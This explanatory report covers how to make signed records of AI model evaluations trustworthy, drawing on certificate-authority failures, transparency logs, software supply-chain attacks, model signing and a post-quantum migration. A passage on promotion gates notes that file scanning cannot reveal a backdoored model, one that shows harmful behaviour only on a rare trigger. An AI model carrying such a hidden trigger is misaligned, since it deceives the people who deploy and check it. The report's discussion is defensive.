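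According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple began to extend the system in June 2026 to Google's data centres, which use processors from NVIDIA and Intel, so it could no longer rely on having built all the hardware itself. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in the system to reduce the risk of tampering with the hardware supply. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the evidence about their software must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

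Apple still approves all the software, wherever it runs. It also uses conventional audits to check things that a log of digests cannot show, such as how staff prepare the servers. Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's examination of Apple management's statement about these controls for the year to 30 April 2026. PricewaterhouseCoopers used much the same format for DigiNotar in 2008, so Ernst & Young's examination is likely to have similar limits.

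The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea to almost any signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes the resulting design, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Its examples come from software and include security test results and lists of components, but the design would also suit the invented record for Larkfield-3.

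Corvane would sign the record, identify Larkfield-3 as its subject and submit it to a log operator. The operator would check Corvane's signature and apply its own rules for accepting statements, which it must also register in the log so that auditors can later check whether it followed them. It would then add the record and return a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues print a sample proof for a log of eight entries, and it contains three digests, as in the example above.

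Corvane would attach the receipt to the record, and the hospital could check the receipt without contacting the log. The receipt is stronger evidence than the promise a browser gets, because the operator may release the receipt only after adding the record. If Corvane discovered a mistake, it could register a correction about the same model, and both versions would remain visible. If a record was too large or sensitive to share, Corvane could register only a digest of it.

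SCITT is still new. In late November 2026, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's status page, showed the architecture as its only completed standard. A second document, on how software should communicate with these logs, was in final editing. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals about AI, on subjects such as records of what AI agents have done, requests that models have refused, and the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Individuals can post such proposals without the IETF's endorsement, so the long list is a sign of interest but little evidence that anyone will use them.

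### Who would check the entries

Some designs for AI evaluations would publish audit results to a log. This would help against forgery. An intruder who misused Corvane's key would have to create a public entry, which Corvane could discover by comparing the log with its own files. Corvane would have good reason to check, because the false record would carry its name.

Logging helps much less if Corvane itself signs a false record, whether by mistake or on purpose. A website owner can recognise a false certificate from its log entry alone, because the owner knows which certificates it ordered. The owner also has a strong reason to complain, since an impostor could rob its customers. Larkfield would probably object to a record that understated its model's refusal rate, but it has less reason to complain about an inflated score, which helps it sell the model.

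The hospital and its patients would suffer from the inflated score, but they cannot tell from the entry whether 97% is correct. Somebody would have to repeat the test, which needs money, the questions and access to the same version of the model. A competitor or academic might do this occasionally, but regular checks would probably require a regulator or another body with the duty and budget to do them. If Corvane had registered only a digest to protect confidential details, outsiders would have even less information. Cloudflare missed false entries for months even though it had its own monitor and a strong motive to find them.

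### What a log leaves out

Browsers can force CAs to log certificates by rejecting unlogged ones, which are then of little use to websites. Nobody has a similar need to log a bad test result, so Larkfield could still publish only the one evaluation it passed out of four. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others. They advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust, but this check would not show the hospital the results that Larkfield withheld.

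It would help if testers had to register each evaluation before running it. An individual proposal on the IETF's list, from September 2026, covers evaluation criteria set before a run. If the log contained plans for four evaluations and a result for only one, the hospital could ask what happened to the other three. But Larkfield could still run the same test privately first, and ask Corvane to register a plan only when it was confident of passing.

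## How browsers removed failing authorities, from 2015

WoSign, Symantec and Entrust all lost browsers' trust without a break-in like DigiNotar's. They broke the industry's rules and then hid their failures or did not fix them. Browser makers had to decide how many failures justified removing a CA, and how to do so without breaking the websites of customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Who could punish a CA

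CAs and browser makers agree on minimum rules for website certificates, called the Baseline Requirements, in an industry body named the CA/Browser Forum. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide through their own root programmes how to punish a CA, and each can stop accepting that CA's certificates in its software. A public website has to work in every major browser, so few websites will buy certificates from a CA that even one of them rejects.

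Chrome judges a CA by whether its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Chrome also considers how a CA discloses and responds to its mistakes. Root programmes expect a CA that breaks a rule to publish an incident report explaining the cause and the repair, and outsiders can question the CA on Mozilla's public mailing list. People first discovered many of the violations by searching the public certificate logs.

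After 2011, browser makers developed a way to remove a CA in phases. The browser keeps accepting certificates issued before a cut-off date and rejects later ones, so existing customers can switch to another CA when their certificates expire. This suits a CA whose old certificates are mostly sound but which browser makers no longer trust to issue new ones. It would not have worked for DigiNotar, because nobody could tell which of its existing certificates were genuine.

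### WoSign and StartCom

In August 2016 the software hosting company GitHub told Google that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, traces unauthorised GitHub certificates to June 2015. A flaw in WoSign's free service let applicants get certificates for domains they had not shown they controlled. A routine review caught the GitHub certificates the next day and WoSign revoked them, but its staff treated the case as a curiosity and did not look for others. WoSign eventually listed 33 affected certificates. One, for an American university, was still valid almost a year after it was issued.

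WoSign had also backdated certificates. CAs had agreed to stop using SHA-1, an older and weaker hash function, on 1 January 2016, and browsers planned to reject SHA-1 certificates issued after that day. WoSign kept issuing them and dated them December 2015. Mozilla estimated that there were about 67. Three contained timestamps from public logs that proved they were issued in January. The evidence for most of the others was circumstantial but strong. WoSign issued this type of certificate almost entirely on working days, yet 62 were dated Sunday 20 December.

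WoSign had meanwhile bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, in a deal completed on 1 November 2015. Mozilla's policy required it to disclose the change of ownership, but WoSign did not. When questions arose, it announced an "equity investment" in StartCom, although it owned 100% of the company. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), representatives of the two companies denied both the backdating and the purchase until the evidence was overwhelming, and this deception led to the decision to remove them.

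Mozilla and Google rejected certificates from WoSign and StartCom dated after 21 October 2016. This penalty was weak because the CA itself wrote the date, and WoSign had already written false ones. Mozilla therefore threatened immediate and permanent removal if it found any more backdating. Google accepted older certificates only if they were in public logs or belonged to websites on a list of known customers, which it shortened over several releases. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome 61, due in September 2017, would drop the list.

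Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign, even though it considered the CA responsible for disclosing known problems to its auditor. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of the violations, while WoSign replied that some of the flaws were too technical for most auditors to find. In the published accounts of DigiNotar, browser makers imposed no equivalent penalty on its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Such a ban gives auditors a reason to look harder, since they can lose all their other clients in the same business after a careless audit.

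### Symantec

Symantec was much harder to remove. It had acquired several of the oldest CAs, and in January 2015 its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones.

In 2015 Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, who included Google. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) reported that the company's staff found several more questionable certificates in the public logs within a few minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google was worried that Symantec had failed to measure the problem even after an internal audit, so it demanded an outside audit and required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required this of all CAs.

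A worse problem surfaced in January 2017, when a post on Mozilla's mailing list reported additional suspicious certificates. Symantec had allowed four partner companies, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, to check applicants and issue certificates under its name. CrossCert's employees had been overriding warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

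Google and Symantec disagreed about how many certificates had been improperly issued. Google said the number had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures* reported Symantec's reply that the true number was 127 and that Google was exaggerating. The figures probably measure different things. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* gives 127 as the number of confirmed cases at CrossCert, but CrossCert had issued over 10,000 certificates and the other partners over 20,000. Symantec agreed to recheck CrossCert's certificates. For the other partners, it used their own records, which may have been unreliable, to decide which certificates to recheck. So most of the 30,000 may have been harmless, but Symantec could not show this.

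Symantec had supervised its partners mainly by reading their audit reports, and the reports were poor. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, leaving out some of the roots it could use. Certisur had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, and a later audit found that untrusted staff could issue certificates. Mozilla noted that serious criticisms in a partner's audit did not appear in Symantec's main one. Anyone who read only the main report would have missed the partners' problems. Mozilla also admitted that it had received some critical audits of Symantec itself and had not objected at the time.

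Removing Symantec at once would have disrupted a large part of the web. Gervase Markham (2017) reproduced Google's reasoning in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Website owners would have had to find a new CA quickly, and users would have seen so many errors that they might have learned to ignore security warnings. If only one browser had acted, users would have blamed that browser. Some websites also had to support old devices that recognised only a few CAs.

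In March 2017 Google proposed rejecting Symantec's certificates by length, beginning with those valid for more than 33 months and reaching those valid for more than nine months early in 2018. After months of public debate, it settled on a plan with fewer steps:

- From 1 December 2017, Symantec could no longer issue certificates that Chrome would accept from its old systems. An independent CA, DigiCert, would issue them instead.
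- From April 2018, Chrome rejected certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016. These were the riskiest because Symantec had not been required to log them all.
- From October 2018, Chrome rejected nearly everything from Symantec's old systems.

Google chose April partly because many companies avoid changing their systems around the end of the year. Mozilla adopted similar dates. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it (Google, *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017).

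The process took 21 months from the mailing-list post to the final step, and during that time users relied on certificates that Google had said it no longer had confidence in. Comodo had been too big to remove in 2011, but Symantec's removal showed that browser makers could remove a large CA if they allowed enough time. It is less clear that they could have done so quickly in an emergency. Google and Apple also had some stake in the decision, because both ran subordinate CAs under Symantec's roots. Google's plan exempted a few such CAs if they had independent operations and audits.

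### Entrust and the removals of 2025

Entrust lost browsers' trust in 2024 because of many smaller failures. Mozilla documented 22 incidents in about three months, mostly involving delays and missed deadlines. Ben Wilson, who runs Mozilla's root programme, asked the company to publish a credible plan by 7 June. He also urged it to set measurable targets for moving customers to automated tools, which would let them replace faulty certificates faster.

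On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 31 October, and in September it moved the cut-off to 11 November. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, but did not allege that anyone had used an Entrust certificate in an attack. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson (2024), blamed the recent incidents on a misreading of the rules and said they did not affect security.

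That defence may be accurate about the individual mistakes, but browser makers rely on a CA to investigate itself and report honestly. A company that repeatedly misses deadlines for minor problems gives them little confidence that it would handle a serious one properly. Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust’s TLS certificates* reports that Mozilla was also unpersuaded by Entrust's revised plan and chose a cut-off of 30 November.

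By then, Chrome had fixed the weakness in the WoSign penalty. It applied the cut-off to the timestamps that outside public logs had put in each certificate, so Entrust could not have avoided the cut-off by backdating certificates.

Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* explained that Entrust's existing customers could keep using their certificates until they expired, and that Entrust had arranged to supply new ones through another CA, SSL.com. But phased removal did not protect everyone. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Andrew Ayer pointed out that a lot of other software, especially on Linux, reuses Mozilla's list of trusted roots. Software that copies the list but cannot apply a cut-off date has to accept all of Entrust's certificates or none.

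Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. It announced the decision on 30 May, and SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reported that Chrome 139 would reject certificates issued after 31 July. The two companies got two months' notice, less than half of what Entrust had received. Google explained the decision in a third post, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, again referring to the value and risk of each CA and to its record of improvement.

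### Trustico and the trouble with revocation

Removing a CA takes months, so browsers need revocation to deal with individual certificates already in use. Revocation often failed because the CA did not act. WoSign overlooked the university's certificate, and Symantec did not revoke all the certificates CrossCert had issued improperly.

A dispute in February 2018 showed how difficult it could be to decide whether to revoke certificates. Trustico, a certificate reseller, asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates that its customers had bought from Symantec's brands. According to DigiCert's account, in Jeremy Rowley's *How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (2018), DigiCert wanted evidence that the private keys had leaked, or confirmation from the website owners, because mass revocation would disrupt their sites. On 27 February Trustico sent DigiCert about 23,000 of the private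 keys.

Only a website's operator should have its private key. Trustico, a reseller, had generated keys for customers on a web page and kept copies, which it said it needed for revocation. It denied that any keys had been compromised and said it had acted because it distrusted Symantec's systems. But it had held keys that could be used to impersonate thousands of websites, and its chief executive had emailed them, according to DigiCert (2018). The Baseline Requirements gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates.

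Customers had about a day to replace their certificates, and many may not have known that Trustico had their keys. A week later Venafi, which sold certificate management software, reported that thousands still had not replaced their certificates.

DigiCert had reason to be cautious, because a CA that revoked certificates on request would let anyone shut down a competitor's website. But strict rules can obstruct a genuine victim. In the same discussion, Google's Ryan Sleevi described an attacker who had apparently compromised the registry for Togo's web addresses and obtained a certificate for google.tg. After Google regained control of the address, it could not prove its claim by any method the CA normally accepted, and it did not have the attacker's private key. The CA revoked the certificate after reviewing other evidence and consulting third parties.

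Even when a CA revokes a certificate promptly, browsers have to find out. Under the older methods, a browser downloaded a list of revoked certificates from the CA or asked the CA's status service about a particular one. If the service did not answer, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a fault at the CA would have made all its customers' websites unreachable. As Mozilla had feared after the Comodo breach, an attacker could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the answer. Asking the service also revealed to the CA which websites people visited, which is how investigators could count DigiNotar's victims.

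Browser makers have increasingly collected revocations themselves and sent them to browsers in advance. Mozilla added WoSign's backdated certificates to its list, OneCRL. An attacker cannot defeat this method by blocking a single request, and it does not disclose which site the user is visiting. It still works only if the CA reports the revocation or the browser maker notices the problem, and if the browser receives updates.

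### Why certificates will last 47 days

An expiry date avoids most of these difficulties. The browser can read it without contacting anyone, and it takes effect even if the CA is careless or dishonest. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce in stages the maximum lifetime of a website certificate, from 398 days to 47. Apple had proposed the change, according to heise online's *47 days*. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records that 25 of the 30 participating CAs voted in favour and none against.

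The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026. Richard Hicks, a specialist in Windows networks, lists the later steps. The last two columns of the table are simple calculations. One assumes that a thief is equally likely to copy the private key at any point in a certificate's life, and that nobody revokes the certificate. The other gives the minimum number of replacements for an organisation with 1,000 certificates.

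| Start of limit | Maximum lifetime | Average time a thief could use the key | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 917 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1,825 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3,650 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7,766 |

The CA Sectigo explained that 47 days allows for monthly replacement with some days to spare. In practice, the organisation in the table would probably make about 12,000 replacements a year.

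The ballot also limits how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that an applicant controls a domain. *Voting Period Begins* (Clint Wilson, 2025) sets out how this limit falls from 398 days to 10 by March 2029. Without this change, a CA could keep issuing short-lived certificates to a domain's former owner for months after the sale.

One objection to shorter certificate lifetimes is the extra work. An organisation that installs certificates by hand can manage this once a year, but Hicks warns that manual processes will not keep up with the new limits. Equipment that cannot use automated tools will need staff time or replacement. When Google wanted to limit Symantec's new certificates to nine months in 2017, Symantec said that shorter lifetimes would increase its customers' expenses, though it supported them for the whole industry and thought automation could offset the cost.

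Google argued that a short limit would cap the damage from any further mistakes and let every website leave a failing CA within nine months by replacing certificates on schedule. The second point seems stronger after Symantec and Trustico. Organisations that already replace certificates automatically every month can do so in an emergency, so browser makers have less reason to tolerate a bad CA just because it is large. The long timetable gives organisations time to prepare, but Scott Helme, a security researcher, regretted that the dates had slipped since the first version of the proposal.

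Short certificate lifetimes don't prevent a fast attack. The interception of Gmail in Iran lasted 25 days, so a 47-day certificate could have stayed valid for most or all of it. Short lifetimes also don't stop an intruder who can keep ordering new certificates. Website owners still need to watch the logs, and CAs still need to revoke certificates quickly.

### Withdrawing the example record

Corvane could withdraw its record for Larkfield-3 if it discovered a mistake. If someone stole Corvane's key, the CA could revoke Corvane's certificate, casting doubt on every record signed with that key. The maker of the hospital's software could stop accepting Corvane's records from a certain date onward, preferably going by dates from a public log, and a government might suspend Corvane as an auditor. The hospital would need software that regularly downloads a list of withdrawn records and warns staff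 if the list is out of date. Six months is too long for a record to stay valid without further checks, so Corvane could keep the test result as a dated statement about the past and separately sign a confirmation, valid for perhaps a week, that Larkfield still serves the configuration Corvane tested. Renewing the confirmation would not require another 1,200 requests, but Corvane would need continuing access to Larkfield's systems. If Corvane lost that access or found a change, it could stop renewing, and the hospital would know within a week that the 97% might no longer apply.

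## Signed software and signed AI models, from 2020

Software makers use certificates much as websites do. A company signs a program with its private key, and the operating system checks the signature and its certificate before installing the program. This practice, called code signing, is a closer precedent for Corvane's record than website certificates are, because it ties a company's name to one exact file.

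### Stolen keys and an outdated hash function

Malware had defeated code signing well before 2020. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was discovered in June 2010. Some of its components carried valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware makers that had nothing to do with it. Its builders had evidently obtained both companies' private keys, though nobody has publicly explained how. The CA that issued the certificates revoked them within weeks, but the worm had already been spreading for months.

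Flame, a spying program that researchers announced in May 2012, posed as a Windows update by using a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its makers forged the certificate without a stolen key by exploiting MD5, an old hash function. Researchers had shown in 2004 that they could produce two different files with the same MD5 digest. A signature covers only the digest, so a signature on one file is also valid for the other. One of Microsoft's licensing systems was still using MD5 years later. In June 2012 Microsoft sent out an emergency update that blocked the certificates involved.

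Microsoft had been warned for eight years but still had one forgotten system using the old function. Browser makers later set a firm deadline for retiring SHA-1, and WoSign evaded it by backdating certificates.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company's network and reached the system that turned its source code into a finished product. They inserted a hidden entry point there, before the signing step. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates and distributed them from March 2020.

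As many as 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders then broke into a much smaller number, including about nine US federal agencies and 100 companies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems.

Customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since signing. Stronger protection for the private key would have made no difference, because SolarWinds itself signed the update in the normal way. The same could happen at Corvane if an intruder got into the software that compiles its results and changed 1,064 refusals to 1,164 a minute before an employee signed the record.

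### Recording how a file was made

After SolarWinds, many software developers took up the idea of signing a record of how a file was built, as well as the file itself. This record, called build provenance, typically gives the file's digest, the exact version of the source code, the build instructions and the identity of the system that ran them.

in-toto, a framework that began as academic research, supplies a format for these statements and a way to check them:

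1. The project's owner signs a plan of the steps a release must go through, such as writing, testing and packaging, and names who may carry out each one.
2. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the digests of the files that went in and the files that came out.
3. The customer's software checks that every step in the plan has a statement from the right party, and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

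Comparing digests reveals whether someone swapped a file between two steps, but not whether someone altered it during a step, because the statement records the digest of whatever the step produced. Security therefore depends heavily on how well the build system is protected.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021, grades how well software's provenance, the record of how it was built, is protected from tampering. Level 1 requires only that the provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, which stops a developer from editing it afterwards. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent build instructions from accessing its signing key. An intruder who takes over the service can still sign a false history. One defense is to build the software twice, on separate systems, and compare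 the digests. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after its 2020 breach.

Developers of AI models mostly cannot verify a model by rebuilding it and comparing digests. Repeating a large training run would be very expensive and would not normally produce identical weights, so the digests would not match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not address the problems particular to AI, including where training data came from and how a model changes over time.

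### Keys that last ten minutes

Stuxnet's makers could use the Taiwanese companies' keys because the companies had to store them for years. Sigstore, the free signing service mentioned earlier, removes the need to store a key at all. A developer signs a release as follows:

1. The developer's software generates a new pair of keys.
2. The developer logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub, and the account provider confirms the identity.
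3. Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and expires after ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file's digest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, which records the time.
5. The software discards the private key.

The certificate will have expired by the time a user checks the file a year later, but this doesn't matter because the log shows that the signature existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The user also has to know which identity to expect. Software that checks only for "a Sigstore signature" would wrongly accept a valid one from a stranger's account.

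An attacker now has to take over the developer's account instead of stealing a key. That may be no harder, but it leaves a public log entry under the developer's name. The developer can find the entry and object to it if somebody is watching the log.

### Signing an AI model

A large model usually consists of many files, which hold pieces of the weights, the settings and the vocabulary that turns text into numbers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, published a specification for signing these sets of files in June 2025. The signer's software computes a digest of each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. Signers can use Sigstore's short-lived keys, an ordinary certificate or a plain key pair.

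NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but signing was still far from universal a year later. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about a model's training and release to the model's files. They designed their proposal assuming that reliable signed histories would often be missing.

The hospital can use a signed manifest to verify that it has the files Larkfield published. The manifest contains no information about how Larkfield trained the model or whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so the hospital needs separate signed claims about both and a way to act on them.

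### A gate for incoming models

Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model must pass before an organisation trains it further or uses it. The gate checks for two sets of claims, each tied to the model's digest. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware behind the model. Release claims cover details such as the file format, whether the files contain code, malware scan results, a summary of basic tests and the permissions the model needs.

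The gate checks the file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files. It can also take in warnings from security tools that monitor models as they run. It then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public site. The model has no signer's identity, and its format allows hidden code to run when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. If the model tries to contact an outside server during a trial run in an isolated environment, the gate blocks the model.

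This is a sensible use of attestations because a missing one has consequences. Browsers made certificate logs effective the same way, by refusing unlogged certificates. But the proposal is a four-page position paper without results. Its main planned measure of success is the share of steps in simulated attacks that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every model would score 100%, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will matter as much. People who face dozens of quarantined models a week are likely to start approving them without checking.

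Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably reveal a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model shows only in response to a rare trigger. A backdoored model from a well-known company could pass checks with complete and properly signed claims, much as SolarWinds' customers installed a properly signed update that contained malicious code.

### Larkfield-3 after compression and fine-tuning

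Suppose the hospital runs Larkfield-3 on its own computers, where it can check the digest of the files. To save money, it compresses the model by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. Later it fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its own patient letters. The digests below are invented.

| What the hospital runs | Digest of the weights | Does Corvane's 97% attach? |
|---|---|---|
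| Larkfield-3 as Corvane tested it | 9f2c71d0…a34be8 | Yes, under the stated test conditions |
| Compressed copy | 4be01a77…c91d02 | No |
| Fine-tuned copy | d3560f9e…17e4b5 | No |
| Original weights plus a separate fine-tuning file | 9f2c71d0…a34be8 | No, although the digest matches |

Tan and colleagues describe claims tied to a digest as non-transferable. This protects the hospital from a supplier who attaches Corvane's result to another model, but the hospital also loses the result when it performs routine maintenance.

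Compression is the less risky of the two changes because it is meant to preserve behaviour, so the hospital might need only a signed link between the two digests and a spot check. If Corvane drew 200 requests at random and the copy refused about 97% of them, the margin of error would be roughly 2.4 percentage points, compared with about one point for the full 1,200. The smaller sample may be enough to confirm that nothing went badly wrong.

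Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and it can weaken refusals even when the new training data is harmless. The hospital should treat the fine-tuned model as a new model and commission the whole test again.

People are most likely to miss the case in the last row of the table. Developers often store the effects of fine-tuning in a small extra file, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Software that checks only the weights will report a match even though the hospital is running a model that behaves differently. OpenSSF's manifest covers the whole collection of files, so an unexpected extra file causes the check to fail. Corvane's record would be safer if it gave the digest of a complete manifest.

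### Nikon's photographs

Camera makers have tried to fight faked pictures by having cameras sign each photograph as they take it. The signature follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Nikon introduced the feature on its Z6III camera in August 2025.

Within weeks a user reported that a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes let it sign a picture it had not taken. The user needed only an ordinary camera with the feature switched on. The key and camera were genuine and the signature was valid, but the claim that this camera had captured the scene was false. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued for it.

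The revocation also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong, because the signatures could not be used to tell their pictures from false ones. DigiNotar's honest customers had lost their certificates for much the same reason. Nikon was fortunate that the service was only weeks old and that the user reported the flaw publicly.

Corvane's equivalent would be signing software that accepts whatever score an employee or another program passes to it. Connecting the software directly to the test would narrow the gap but might not close it, since Nikon's signing software was already inside the camera. Corvane would also have to test every way a score can reach the signing software, including through features that nobody designed with signing in mind.

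### When the mathematics fails

All these repairs assume that nobody can sign without the private key. With P-256, a widely used type of signature key, the private key is a secret number *k* and the public key is *Q* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing *Q* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but computing *k* from *Q* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best published method, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

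A better method would let an attacker calculate Corvane's private key from its public key. The attacker would not have to break into anything, so Corvane's security staff would see nothing unusual. Replacing the key with another of the same type would not help.

Cryptographers may call a scheme broken whether the better method takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps or 2⁸⁰, but the same computer would need about 40,000 years for the first and two weeks for the second.

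### The disclosures of December 2026

In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also included finding and removing several unapproved methods, some widely used on websites. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

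Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement three days later. They said the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics. The companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, starting with critical systems.

The companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, how their attacks work or exactly when they found them. They have also not said how much computing power an attack would take, or whether it would let someone forge signatures, read encrypted messages or both.

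Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He based this on the NSA's guidance, which asked operators to look for these curves but still allowed P-384, a larger curve, and RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He also thought the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the agencies had not mentioned a major advance in quantum computing.

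Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. His objection is good, and leaves Valsorda's reading plausible but unproven. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected other hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

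Corvane doesn't need to settle this argument, because it will have to stop using all these algorithms within a few years anyway. The hints are a reason to replace any P-256 keys first.

### Moving to new signatures

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan in October 2026. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) says the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will disallow the old algorithms after 2035, with an earlier target of 2031 for federal digital signatures. On 3 December, about five weeks after publishing the plan, NIST (2026) told organisations to accelerate the transition aggressively, and Soghoian notes that it promised a faster timetable soon.

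Corvane has a choice of replacements. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, compare the main ones:

| Algorithm | Based on | Signature size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes | Newer mathematics, less studied |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | Large signatures, slow to produce |
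| XMSS and LMS | Hash functions | 2,500 to 12,000 bytes | The signer must never reuse part of the key |

A P-256 signature is about 64 bytes, so all of these are much larger. Size matters to a website that sends signatures to millions of visitors, but hardly at all to a testing firm that might sign a few hundred records a year. D'Onghia and Lioy favour hash-based signatures where security has to last, because cryptographers have studied hash functions for longer. This caution gained some support in July 2026, when researchers using Claude found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was not in use anywhere, and NIST remains confident in the standards it has approved. Still, Corvane could easily sign each record with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. If the hospital required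 both signatures, a forger would have to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics.

Corvane's new signatures protect the hospital only once the hospital's software stops accepting the old algorithm, P-256. Until then, a forger can produce a record in the old format. Hurst similarly points out that every computer that still trusts an old root certificate remains exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement.

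Replacing a signature algorithm can take a very long time. An individual draft posted at the IETF lists what has to change, including software libraries, the hardware that stores keys, CAs and internet protocols. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing website addresses that US federal agencies had to adopt by December 2009. Almost 17 years later, scans still find federal domains without it. Some equipment cannot change at all because, according to Bootlin's *The NIST’s new plan for digital signatures*, many small devices check their start-up software with code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change algorithms, not by their faith in any one of them. A hospital buying software to check attestations should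 ask how easily its algorithms can be changed before signing the contract.

### What happens to old records

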